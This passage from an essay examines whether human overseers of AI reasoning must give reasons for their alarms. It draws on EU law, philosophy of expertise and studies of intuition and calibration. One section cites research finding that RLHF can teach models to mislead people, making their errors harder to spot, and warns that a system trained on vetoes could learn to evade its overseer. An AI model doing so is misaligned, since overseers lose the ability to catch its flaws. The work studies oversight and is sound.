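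The requirement could also discourage her from raising alarms. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. If having to defend each alarm had led the overseer to withhold half her alarms in the batch of a thousand, more or less at random, she would have caught about eight flawed pieces instead of sixteen.

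Finally, reasons make it easier to hold an overseer to consistency. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. An official who refuses a claim because the medical certificate is over a year old has, at least provisionally, committed herself to refusing other claims with certificates that old. If she then pays one, people can ask her what the difference was. An overseer who only raises an alarm makes no such commitment. She might flag one manuscript and pass another with the same flaw, and nobody could accuse her of inconsistency until somebody had found the flaw in both.

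Schauer saw this commitment as a drawback as well as a benefit, because a person who gives a reason binds herself in cases she has not yet seen. The drawback could be serious for an overseer whose system keeps producing new kinds of error. If she announced that she was looking for divisions by zero, she might come to overlook other errors. Her employer can check her consistency without relying on her reasons, by slipping the same piece into two batches under different titles and seeing whether she reacts both times. This would show whether her alarms were consistent but not whether they were fair.

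### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with whether oversight works. Under Article 14, oversight of high-risk systems "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must build these systems so that their overseers can do certain things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Here is how the overseer at the benefits agency compares with those requirements.

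| What Article 14 expects an overseer to be able to do | The overseer at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations | Only roughly, through its error rate |
| Stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much | Yes |
| Interpret the output correctly | She understands what it recommends, but not the reasoning behind it |
| Decide not to use the output, or override it | Yes |
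| Interrupt the system safely | Yes, if it has a working stop button |

Nothing on the list requires her to explain an override. It is also unclear how much understanding is enough. Langer and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to test whether an overseer understands a system's limits, and that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. European and international bodies were still drafting such standards in 2025. Corrêa and colleagues say that the Act does not focus on accountability, although its division of duties between those who build AI systems and those who use them will affect who is held accountable for what.

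In one case the Act makes it harder to accept an output than to reject it. When a system identifies someone by remote biometrics, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. One overseer who does not believe the match can block action by withholding her confirmation, and she does not have to give a reason.

Laux describes an amendment to the draft, proposed by the European Parliament, that would have required overseers not to interfere if doing so would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. To follow this rule, an overseer would have needed some idea of what would happen if she stopped the system, which an alarm does not give her. The adopted article leaves the amendment out.

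Article 86 comes closer to helping the man whose claim the agency refused. It covers most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that he considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights, he can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

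It is debatable whether this right covers him, because the agency refused the claim against the system's recommendation. If it does, the agency has the duty to explain, not the individual overseer. The agency could truthfully tell him that the system recommended payment and an overseer rejected the recommendation. But a court might well doubt that this describes the "main elements" of the decision, since nobody can state the grounds for it.

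The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, which include decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or explicit consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article still covers a decision if a human merely rubber-stamps the automated result. Laux cites guidance from EU data-protection authorities that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

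People subject to such automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far a change in her personal data would have altered the result might be.

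This is close to what Grimm requires for understanding, an answer to the question "What if things had been different?". The overseer cannot give the man such an answer, and the ruling does not oblige her to, because it concerns automated decisions. If a computer had refused his claim with no real human involvement, he could have asked the agency which facts about him would have changed the outcome. But he probably does not have this right, because the overseer made a real decision. National administrative law may still give him a remedy, since it often requires public authorities to give reasons for refusing a benefit.

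None of these texts requires an overseer to explain her own override, and neither does the EDPS document, which offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful if active human involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it has a positive effect on outcomes. It does say that automated systems should offer "a clear rationale" for how they reached a decision.

### Whether the demand is a double standard

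In "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to ask machines for reasons that we do not ask of people. They point out that human decisions are opaque too. A judge cannot inspect the workings of her own brain, and her written reasons may not match what moved her. We accept explanations from people in terms of their beliefs and goals, and Zerilli and his colleagues argue that we should generally ask algorithms for the same sort of explanation rather than a full account of their inner workings.

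The overseer's defenders can use this argument against anyone who wants to know exactly which features of a text made her suspicious, since no one expects that of a judge. But her critics usually want to know only what she took to count against the man's claim. She can't provide even this ordinary kind of explanation, which Zerilli and his colleagues accept. Her record explains why she stopped the payment, but not why she thinks there is an error.

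The comparison with other professionals also depends on what the overseer's veto does. A tribunal judge who turns down a disability claim has to write reasons, so expecting reasons from an overseer whose veto ends the matter holds her to the same standard. A lawyer who asks a colleague to reread a contract because something about it bothers her does not have to explain herself before he agrees. If the overseer's veto only sends the claim to a second official, who decides it and gives reasons, it would be unfair to demand more of her than of the lawyer.

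Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply to Zerilli and his colleagues in "Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency" (2022), arguing that we should sometimes demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, and the manufacturer explains that the software misclassified her as a plastic bag. We might accept a similar explanation from a human driver, because we know roughly how people make such mistakes. But engineers trying to prevent the next crash would need to know how the software made that mistake.

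Their argument is not a reason to ask more of overseers than of other people. It does make the overseer's position more awkward, because an AI system whose reasoning is superhuman cannot meet the higher standard in any way that she could follow. She can't supply the missing explanation either, even if her critics think that somebody must make up for it and that it should be her.

A better argument for requiring reasons is about scale. A flaw in an algorithm can affect everyone who uses it, which is one reason to inspect algorithms more closely than individual people. An overseer who reviews every recommendation from an agency's system can affect a similar number of people. If she is uneasy about claims from one district, the whole district suffers. Asking her for reasons might not reveal this, since she may not know it herself. The agency could find out by counting how many claims she vetoes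 in each district and having someone else recheck a sample of those she vetoed and those she passed.

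## Whether expert feeling is open to rational assessment

Rechecking a sample of the overseer's vetoes won't show the benefits agency whether her unease about one man's claim rests on a reason she could state with help. She can meet a demand for reasons, with effort, only if such a reason exists.

The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell debated a closely related question, whether concepts shape what experts do when they act without deliberating. The dispute began with a lecture by Dreyfus in 2005 and continued in papers published in 2007 and a book of essays in 2013.

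### The chess player and the second baseman

Dreyfus thinks that beginners follow rules and experts leave them behind. At their best, experts are in a state he calls absorbed coping, responding directly to the situation without attending to themselves or to what they are doing. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, borrows an example from Maurice Merleau-Ponty: as we get up to leave a room, our hand already takes account of the shape of the door handle. Dreyfus says we just go out, without seeing it *as* a door handle. Dreyfus also heard a grandmaster say that, when very short of time, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he has taken in the position.

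Dreyfus and his brother Stuart asked the international master Julio Kaplan to add numbers, read aloud at about one a second, while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own, which suggests that he didn't need much deliberate analysis to choose good moves. But this was one player in one series of games, and a player too busy to analyse may still be using concepts.

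Dreyfus's other main example is Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch had been one of the best fielders in baseball until he began to miss the simple throw to first base. Dreyfus believes this happened because Knoblauch had started to think about how he was throwing. He could still throw well when the play was too fast for him to think.

If Dreyfus is right, critics are mistaken to ask the overseer for reasons. On his view, absorbed action involves no concepts, so she has no reasons to report. Asking will also make her worse, because attending to an action while performing it reduces expertise to mere competence.

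McDowell answers that Dreyfus has too narrow an idea of what concepts are. Someone who sees a shade of colour that she cannot name can still remember it and think that *that* shade would suit her kitchen, so her experience has content she can reason about. McDowell thinks that all adult human experience is conceptual in this sense, because its content could be put into words even if it never is. On his view, a chess master absorbed in a game knows what he is doing and could say why he made a move. Knoblauch, when he was playing well, knew that he was throwing to first base to get the runner out, though he paid no attention to this.

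McDowell argued that Knoblauch's throw was ruined because he had begun to treat the small movements that make up a throw as things he had to do one by one, not because of thought as such. Dreyfus accepted this explanation in a footnote, but still held that ordinary monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to break the flow and worsen performance.

Dreyfus also objects that McDowell is too quick to infer from people's having a capacity that they are using it. People can sometimes put their experience into words, but it doesn't follow that they are using this capacity the rest of the time, just as a woman who speaks French isn't using her French when she ties her shoes.

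Much depends on what "could be put into words" means. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the 2013 book *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* considers how Knoblauch might explain a good throw. He can truthfully say that he was trying to get the runner out, but that doesn't explain why he threw just as he did at that moment. He might offer a more detailed analysis, but if Dreyfus is right, he would be reconstructing the throw afterwards, and his account might not match whatever guided his arm. The reviewer thinks McDowell never deals with this problem. The overseer's answers have the same two faults, since "It seemed wrong" is true but uninformative and "step 40 looks weak" may be a reconstruction.

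Dreyfus's theory fits the overseer's alarm badly, even though he seems to be on her side. Following Martin Heidegger, he allows that people use concepts when their equipment fails, for example when a carpenter notices that a hammer is too heavy for the job. He also supposes that the brain compares how an activity is going with how it went in the past, and sends "an alarm signal" if something is going wrong. The person then pays attention and makes adjustments. An overseer who senses that a manuscript is wrong has already reached this stage. She has stopped to think about it, and she may have all afternoon to decide what to do.

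Dreyfus's account may excuse an expert from explaining what produced an intuitive signal, but not from explaining her decision to act on it. He says he takes responsibility for his absorbed actions because he can break them off.

### Experts who go on thinking

Both philosophers assume that experts at their best act without deliberating. The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, disputes this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she describes dancers who deliberate about how to respond to the music and whisper instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to themselves. She points out that Knoblauch never said that thinking caused his trouble. In *Chess and the conscious mind*, she reports two small studies of chess players and argues that people deliberate consciously even in games where each player has one minute in total.

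Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011), in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, take a similar middle view. They hold that skill consists of "building and accessing flexible links between knowing and doing". A batsman has less than half a second to play a fast ball, yet his stroke can reflect what he knows about the bowler, the pitch and the state of the match. The most experienced cricketer they interviewed tells himself "watch the ball, play straight" each time the bowler reaches his delivery stride. Sutton and colleagues think the words help him reset and gather himself, rather than instruct his body.

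Other studies also support a view of expertise between Dreyfus's and his opponents'. *What is skilled coping?*, based on interviews with a professional string quartet, describes states ranging from close reflection to something like a trance. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* argues that expert chess combines intuition with deliberate search, against both Dreyfus and an earlier paper by Montero and a co-author defending the rationality of chess intuition.

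Much of this evidence comes from interviews with a few performers, so it is a poor guide to how common such thinking is. It also doesn't show that the thoughts experts report are the reasons for what they do. But if the overseer does think as she reads, she could record some of those thoughts without stopping to analyse them. Marking the margin where her unease began would take a second and show a colleague where to start looking.

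### Whether she can say it and whether others can test it

The debate conflates whether an expert can state her grounds with whether other people can test them, two questions that matter separately for oversight. Joseph Rouse, a contributor to the 2013 book, comes close to separating them. He thinks Dreyfus is describing whether experts use concepts when they act, while McDowell is asking whether we can assess their actions by rational standards, so both could be right. The reviewer objects that on Dreyfus's view we can assess expert action only coarsely, because we cannot assess the fine sensitivities that guide it.

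An expert can state grounds that others then test and find false. Many cricket batsmen believe that they keep their eye on the ball, and have a strong sense of doing so. Researchers who tracked their eyes found that elite players look away from the ball, towards the place where they expect it to bounce, and do so earlier than novices.

An overseer's unease may also come from a bad source, such as the name of the man whose claim she vetoed. O'Connor's *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest* argues that if nobody can reconstruct absorbed actions, as Dreyfus claims, then they lie outside the space of reasons, and we can no longer ask whether someone acted for the wrong reasons. That would be alarming in this case, but the agency can test for bias without the overseer reconstructing anything. It can show overseers matched claims that differ only in the claimant's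 name and compare how often they raise an alarm. O'Connor's worry is therefore serious only where the person's own account is the only way to learn her grounds.

This kind of testing is limited because someone has to think of the name as a possible influence before varying it. The overseer's own account is one source of ideas about what to vary, so the agency has a reason to ask her even if it does not trust her answer.

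### Nurses who learned to name their signs

The best evidence that people can put such feelings into words comes from neonatal intensive care. In the early 1990s Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before its blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the nurses could not at first describe how they did this. When the interviewers took them through particular cases, they identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, which suggests the nurses weren't just repeating what they had learned about infection in general.

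Gary Klein, whose group developed the interview technique, writes in *Insight* (2011) that we cannot explicitly trace the origins of our intuitive judgements. The technique doesn't require people to do this. Researchers ask them what happened and what they noticed, then infer from many such accounts what the judgement was based on.

*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes how the interviews work. Militello studied necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the newborns who develop it and whose early signs are easy to miss. At three hospitals, she interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses whom their managers had nominated as experts, and 5 with one to three years in intensive care, for up to two hours each. Each nurse recalled a baby in whom she had rightly suspected the disease. The nurse and the interviewers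 drew up a timeline of the case and marked each point where her view changed. The interviewers then asked what she had noticed and thought at each point.

Militello also asked each nurse for a case in which her hunch was wrong and one in which she had missed the disease. These questions matter because a nurse who recalls only her successes will name signs that were present when she was right, but not how often healthy babies had the same signs.

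The interviews produced 117 changes of view. Two people independently coded a sample of 24 and agreed well on which signs the nurse had noticed and how worried she was, with a kappa of about 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed less well on what she did next, with a kappa of about 0.50. The signs formed a pattern that was missing from nursing textbooks. Almost any early sign has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone, so experienced nurses check the baby's chart for such an explanation, and worry when signs from different groups appear together.

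An overseer's alarm could work in the same way. Suppose a manuscript alarms her because it introduces a new symbol late, cites a result in an unusual form and then speeds up, though each of these would be harmless alone. She can't tell a manager which step is wrong, because she was reacting to the combination, but she may have plenty to say if he asks what else was odd about the manuscript.

But the nursing studies don't show that interviews recover an expert's real grounds. Militello expected the experienced nurses to assess babies differently from the less experienced ones, and found few differences. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the skill. The interviews may also have partly recovered what colleagues tell one another on the ward. Researchers confirmed the signs of infection with nurses at a second hospital, but agreement between nurses is weaker evidence than a count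 of how often the signs preceded an infection. One item in Militello's framework, "look of the baby", is hardly more specific than a hunch. This interview method has also had limited use in nursing. A conference review, *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, found eight distinct studies.

The technique would be harder to apply to superhuman reasoning. A nurse's interviewers can look up what a swollen abdomen means, but a mathematician's colleagues may understand the manuscript no better than she does. They could still record what she noticed and check whether it appears more often in work that later turns out to be flawed.

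### Sincere reasons that are false

Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect decision makers to explain their decisions accurately, and cite "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

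Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own judgements as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. Someone might say they preferred a pair of stockings because it was soft, for example, even if they preferred it because it was on the right. Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An overseer alarmed by an obvious gap in an argument will therefore probably say so, but one alarmed by the typeface may still blame the argument.

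The choice-blindness experiments are more unsettling because people defended choices they had not made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Explanations of the switched choices were as confident and detailed as explanations of real ones.

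Neither study involved experts working in their own field. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer one, whereas flawed and sound manuscripts do differ. The studies therefore don't show that an expert's reasons are usually false, but they do show that sincerity, confidence and detail are poor evidence that a reason is true. Even if an agency finds an overseer's explanations convincing, it has learned little about why she raised the alarm.

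This evidence gives some support to both sides of the dispute between Dreyfus and McDowell. The nurses could put much of what they had noticed into words, as McDowell would expect. The stocking buyers also gave reasons, but theirs were the kind of reconstruction that Dreyfus's defenders warn about. Being able to give a reason is therefore a poor test of whether a reason guided someone.

### When describing gets in the way

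Having to give reasons might also damage the ability itself. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, and others did an unrelated task. Later, 64% of those who had not described him could pick him out of eight photographs, but only 38% of those who had described him could. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

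Later studies found smaller effects, so in 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance. In one version, run by 31 laboratories, people described the robber straight after the video and saw the photographs about 20 minutes later. They were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. In the other, run by 22 laboratories, people waited 20 minutes, described him and then saw the photographs immediately. They were 16 points less likely to identify him. The effect is real but smaller than the original study suggested, and it is much larger when the description comes just before the judgement.

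It is less clear why describing a face makes people less likely to identify it later. The robber was always among the photographs, so the experiment could not show whether describing him made people worse at recognising faces or only more cautious about choosing one. Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky reported in 2004 that describers became more reluctant to pick anyone, and that the effect disappeared when they had to choose. In signal-detection terms, describing a face may raise the threshold for choosing rather than reduce sensitivity. An overseer affected in this way would raise fewer alarms, both true and false.

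The participants in these studies weren't judging arguments, but two other studies come closer to testing evaluation. In 1991 Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed their reasons. In 1996 Joseph Melcher and Schooler asked people to recognise a wine they had tasted earlier. Describing the wine impaired recognition among regular wine drinkers without formal training, but not among novices or trained experts. Melcher and Schooler suggest that the regular drinkers' ability to taste wine had developed further than their vocabulary for describing it.

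The overseer is most like the regular drinkers, since she notices far more than she can describe. If the explanation is right, people like her lose the most accuracy when they have to put their judgements into words, and she might lose less once she had learned a good vocabulary for faults. No study has tested this on people reviewing AI reasoning. As a rough illustration, if her hit rate fell by 16 points, she would miss about three more of every twenty flawed pieces.

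### Asking without spoiling the alarm

Institutions should therefore record the alarm before asking for a reason. The overseer would flag the piece, say how strong the feeling is and perhaps mark where it began. The software would lock the entry so that neither she nor her manager could revise it once she was asked to explain. If she has to give the reason first, she may talk herself out of a good alarm, and nobody will know she had it.

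It is harder to decide how long to wait before asking for the reason. Memory fades, so there is a case for asking at once, but explaining one judgement might affect her judgement of the next piece. Chad Dodson and his colleagues found in 1997 that describing one face could worsen recognition of another. A sensible compromise is to interview her at the end of a batch, with her marks in front of her. Dreyfus would have less to object to in this arrangement, because his complaint is about monitoring during the performance itself. He writes in *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007) that monitoring is invaluable for solving problems, learning new skills and receiving coaching.

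The choice of interviewer also matters. Her manager is a poor choice if she fears that he will mark her down for weak answers, and so are the developers, who may want the alarm withdrawn. The interviewer should know the field well enough to follow up on what she says, but should not yet know whether the piece is flawed. Someone who knows that the fault is at step 40 can lead her to it, and the participants who defended the wrong photograph show how readily people accept suggestions. After the tests come back, a second interview can cover the pieces she missed and the 49 sound ones that alarmed her, as Militello's did with missed cases and mistaken hunches.

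An investigator can also look for her grounds without interviewing her. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's 11 scales and applied it to new cases. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on, because people apply their habits inconsistently. An investigator could likewise check whether a manuscript's length, changes of notation or citations predict the overseer's alarms. With only 65 alarms, the model would have to be simple, and it could include only features that somebody had thought to measure.

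A stated reason for a feeling is best treated as a hypothesis that needs two tests. Suppose an overseer says she becomes uneasy when a term changes its meaning partway through an argument. The first test is whether pieces in the next batch that do this contain flaws more often than the others. The second is whether she flags them more often. If only the first succeeds, she has misidentified the cause of her unease but found a useful sign of flaws, which colleagues can look for without her. If only the second succeeds, she has identified the cause correctly, and her institution has learned that she reacts to something harmless.

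A mistake in the reason an expert gives for her alarm is not enough grounds for dismissing the alarm, since the flaw may lie elsewhere in the piece. Until somebody has checked the rest, her alarm still deserves some of the weight that her track record gives it.

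## Whether alarms can be calibrated on reasoning the overseer cannot follow

A track record can give weight to an alarm only if someone has found out which pieces of reasoning were flawed. The record matters to some extent on all four positions, since even someone who thinks overseers owe people reasons would not want an overseer who did no better than chance. But it is unclear whether anyone can become reliable at judging reasoning she cannot follow, or how an institution would know that she had.

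### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. When they worked on the subject together, they expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition: something in the situation acts as a cue to a pattern in the expert's memory, and the memory supplies the answer. An intuition can therefore be skilled only if it meets two conditions:

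- The environment contains valid cues, meaning features that have a stable relationship to what happens next.
- The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

Kahneman and Klein would trust an experienced fire commander's hunch that a building is about to collapse over a trader's hunch about a share price, however sure the trader feels. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some sign of it, and the commander has seen many fires. The trader has no valid cues to learn, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

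Feeling sure is a poor guide because the feeling can persist despite evidence that one is wrong. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt just as strongly that he knew each candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is.

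### Whether flawed reasoning leaves signs

The first condition requires only that flawed pieces differ from sound ones in some regular way that the overseer can perceive. She doesn't have to follow the argument or name the cues, just as a child can recognise dogs without being able to say how.

Research on expertise gives some reason for optimism. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found that experience produced real expertise in physicists, mathematicians and accountants, but not in stockbrokers or intelligence analysts. Shanteau thought it helped if the thing being judged, such as a manuscript, did not change. Kahneman and Klein also count the ability to recognise an anomalous case among the marks of authentic expertise, which is the ability the overseer needs.

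However, they think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and have trouble seeing where the boundary lies. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a mathematician may be excellent at sensing mistakes in her students' proofs but unable to sense them in a machine's 300-page proof, though she might feel equally uneasy about both kinds of proof.

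Whether an AI system's errors leave signs probably depends on the system. When a system loses track of an assumption, its notation may change at the same point, but a subtle error in one step of an otherwise perfect argument may give the overseer nothing to react to.

Training can also remove signs of error. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this kind of training can make a model's errors harder for people to notice without making the model better at its task. Wrong answers came with more consistent arguments, and wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. The models were small and the reviewers had only a few minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.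 But it gives developers a reason not to train a system on the overseer's vetoes, because the system might learn to avoid whatever makes her uneasy instead of learning to avoid flaws.

### Whether the overseer can learn them

The second condition, feedback, is harder to meet. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience can produce expertise only if it provides immediate, accurate feedback. A nurse who suspects an infection soon sees the blood test result, but an overseer who approves a flawed proof may not learn of the flaw for ten years, if at all.

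Even an institution that runs tests may give her only half the feedback she needs. If it tests only the pieces she flags, she will learn that 49 of her 65 alarms were false, but not that she missed four flaws. This can help her raise fewer false alarms, but not notice the flaws she overlooks. If a veto ends the matter and nobody tests any of the pieces, she gets no feedback.

Misleading feedback would be worse. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from Robin Hogarth, who calls environments that teach people the wrong lessons "wicked". An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and many of them then fell ill. An overseer could have a milder version of this problem. If specialists search the pieces she flags much harder than the others, they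 will find something to complain about in most 200-page manuscripts, and she will conclude that she is nearly always right.

Even good feedback may not help quickly. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people read a model's chain of thought and predicted whether the outcome would be safe. The half who had received labelled examples were 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the others, and they agreed with one another less. One participant studied the examples for over an hour and still could not find a consistent strategy. Another estimated that it would take at least 12 hours to study all 100 properly. There were too few participants to show that the examples did harm, and an hour is far less than the prolonged practice that Kahneman and Klein have in mind. But the result suggests that an institution can't train an overseer just by giving her a file of scored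 cases.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, recommends that overseers regularly practise without the system, as pilots do. Like the practice that Lin and colleagues recommend, this would do little to help an overseer judge superhuman reasoning, because without the system there is none to practise on.

### How much twenty flaws can show

Suppose the overseer has learned the signs and caught 16 of 20 flaws, as in the running example. The 95% interval for her hit rate runs from about 56% to 94%, by a more cautious method than the one used earlier. Her false-alarm rate is known much more precisely, to between about 4% and 7%, because the batch contained 980 sound pieces. The institution would need about 250 flaws to know her hit rate to within five percentage points. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to identify every flaw in more than 12,000 pieces.

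The interval also depends on the assumption that the next flaws will be like the last ones. Suppose developers retrain the system and a different kind of flaw becomes common, one the overseer catches only 40% of the time. Sound pieces look the same as before, so her false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

| In a batch of 1,000 | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
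| Flaws passed | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 25% | 14% |
| Share of passed pieces that are flawed | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Three times as many flaws now get through, and she can't feel the difference, because a flaw she misses feels to her like a sound piece. Kahneman and Klein write that nothing in a person's experience distinguishes correct intuitions from those that come from a poor source. If she keeps saying "one chance in four" at each alarm, she is now overconfident, even though she learned that figure from her record.

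Her manager might not notice either. She raises 57 alarms instead of 65, but the number varies by about seven from batch to batch by chance. Testing every flagged piece would show that 8 of the 57 were flawed, but that could also be bad luck, so it might take several batches to be sure that something had changed.

A statistical model that looks for the same signs could be more consistent than the overseer, but it would be hard to build. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas outperformed experts in about half of the studies and experts outperformed formulas in only eight. Consistency helps formulas, as it helped Goldberg's models of his clinicians. To build such a model, however, an institution needs a reliable way to tell which past cases were flawed and some assurance that conditions won't change. Superhuman reasoning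 makes flawed cases hard to identify, and conditions may change whenever the AI is retrained.

### One correct call in 1983

Probably the best-known hunch about a machine's error came from Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the centre that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when they reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He correctly judged that the warning was false and told his commander so. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as a launch.

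Petrov had reasons for distrusting the alert, although the story sounds like one of an unexplained alarm that saved the world. He told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut", as quoted by Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. But according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also knew that ground radar, which he trusted more than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. He is therefore less like the overseer than like a reviewer who can say why a proof must be wrong before finding the mistake.

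"I was only 50/50", Petrov says in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). If he was calibrated, he would have been right in about half of such cases, but one case is not enough to check that. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% interval for his hit rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, and an officer who tossed a coin would have had an even chance of doing as well.

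An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right that night, and about every other warning of an American nuclear attack that the Soviet Union ever received, because no attack came. To tell Petrov apart from this officer, we would need to know what Petrov would have done if the missiles had been real.

We have also heard of Petrov because he was right. If a hundred overseers each guess about one difficult manuscript, about fifty will guess correctly, and a manager who then trusts those fifty has learned nothing about their skill. An institution that remembers its overseers' spectacular successes and forgets their ordinary mistakes will make much the same error.

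Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, played down the importance of Petrov's decision. He told the Associated Press that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, the world's safety depended less on one officer's judgement than on a second source of evidence, which overseers of superhuman reasoning often lack.

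### How well people catch errors in AI work

Recent experiments mostly involve work that the reviewers could follow, so their results are probably better than an overseer of superhuman reasoning could expect.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts noticed 29% of the errors that were two points out, 41% of those three points out and 55% of those four points out. Overall, if we picked one planted error and one correct rating at random, the experts would doubt the planted error more about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

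On the same measure, the overseer in the running example would score about 0.96 if her unease follows the bell curves described earlier. An overseer with only the experts' ability and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 27% of flaws. The assumed hit rate of 80% is therefore optimistic even for experts judging videos they could watch themselves.

*SciΠvot* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. With help from an AI assistant, people new to a project compared two versions of a research plan, one of which included a correction. They picked the corrected version 73.4% of the time. However, they knew that one plan was better, whereas an overseer with a single manuscript doesn't know whether it needs correcting.

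Superficial signs of quality can make people less likely to resist errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians did better overall with a language model's help. But when the model's answer cited a source that supported it, the share of wrong recommendations they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, and some may have judged it so because the answer had already convinced them. Explanations may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

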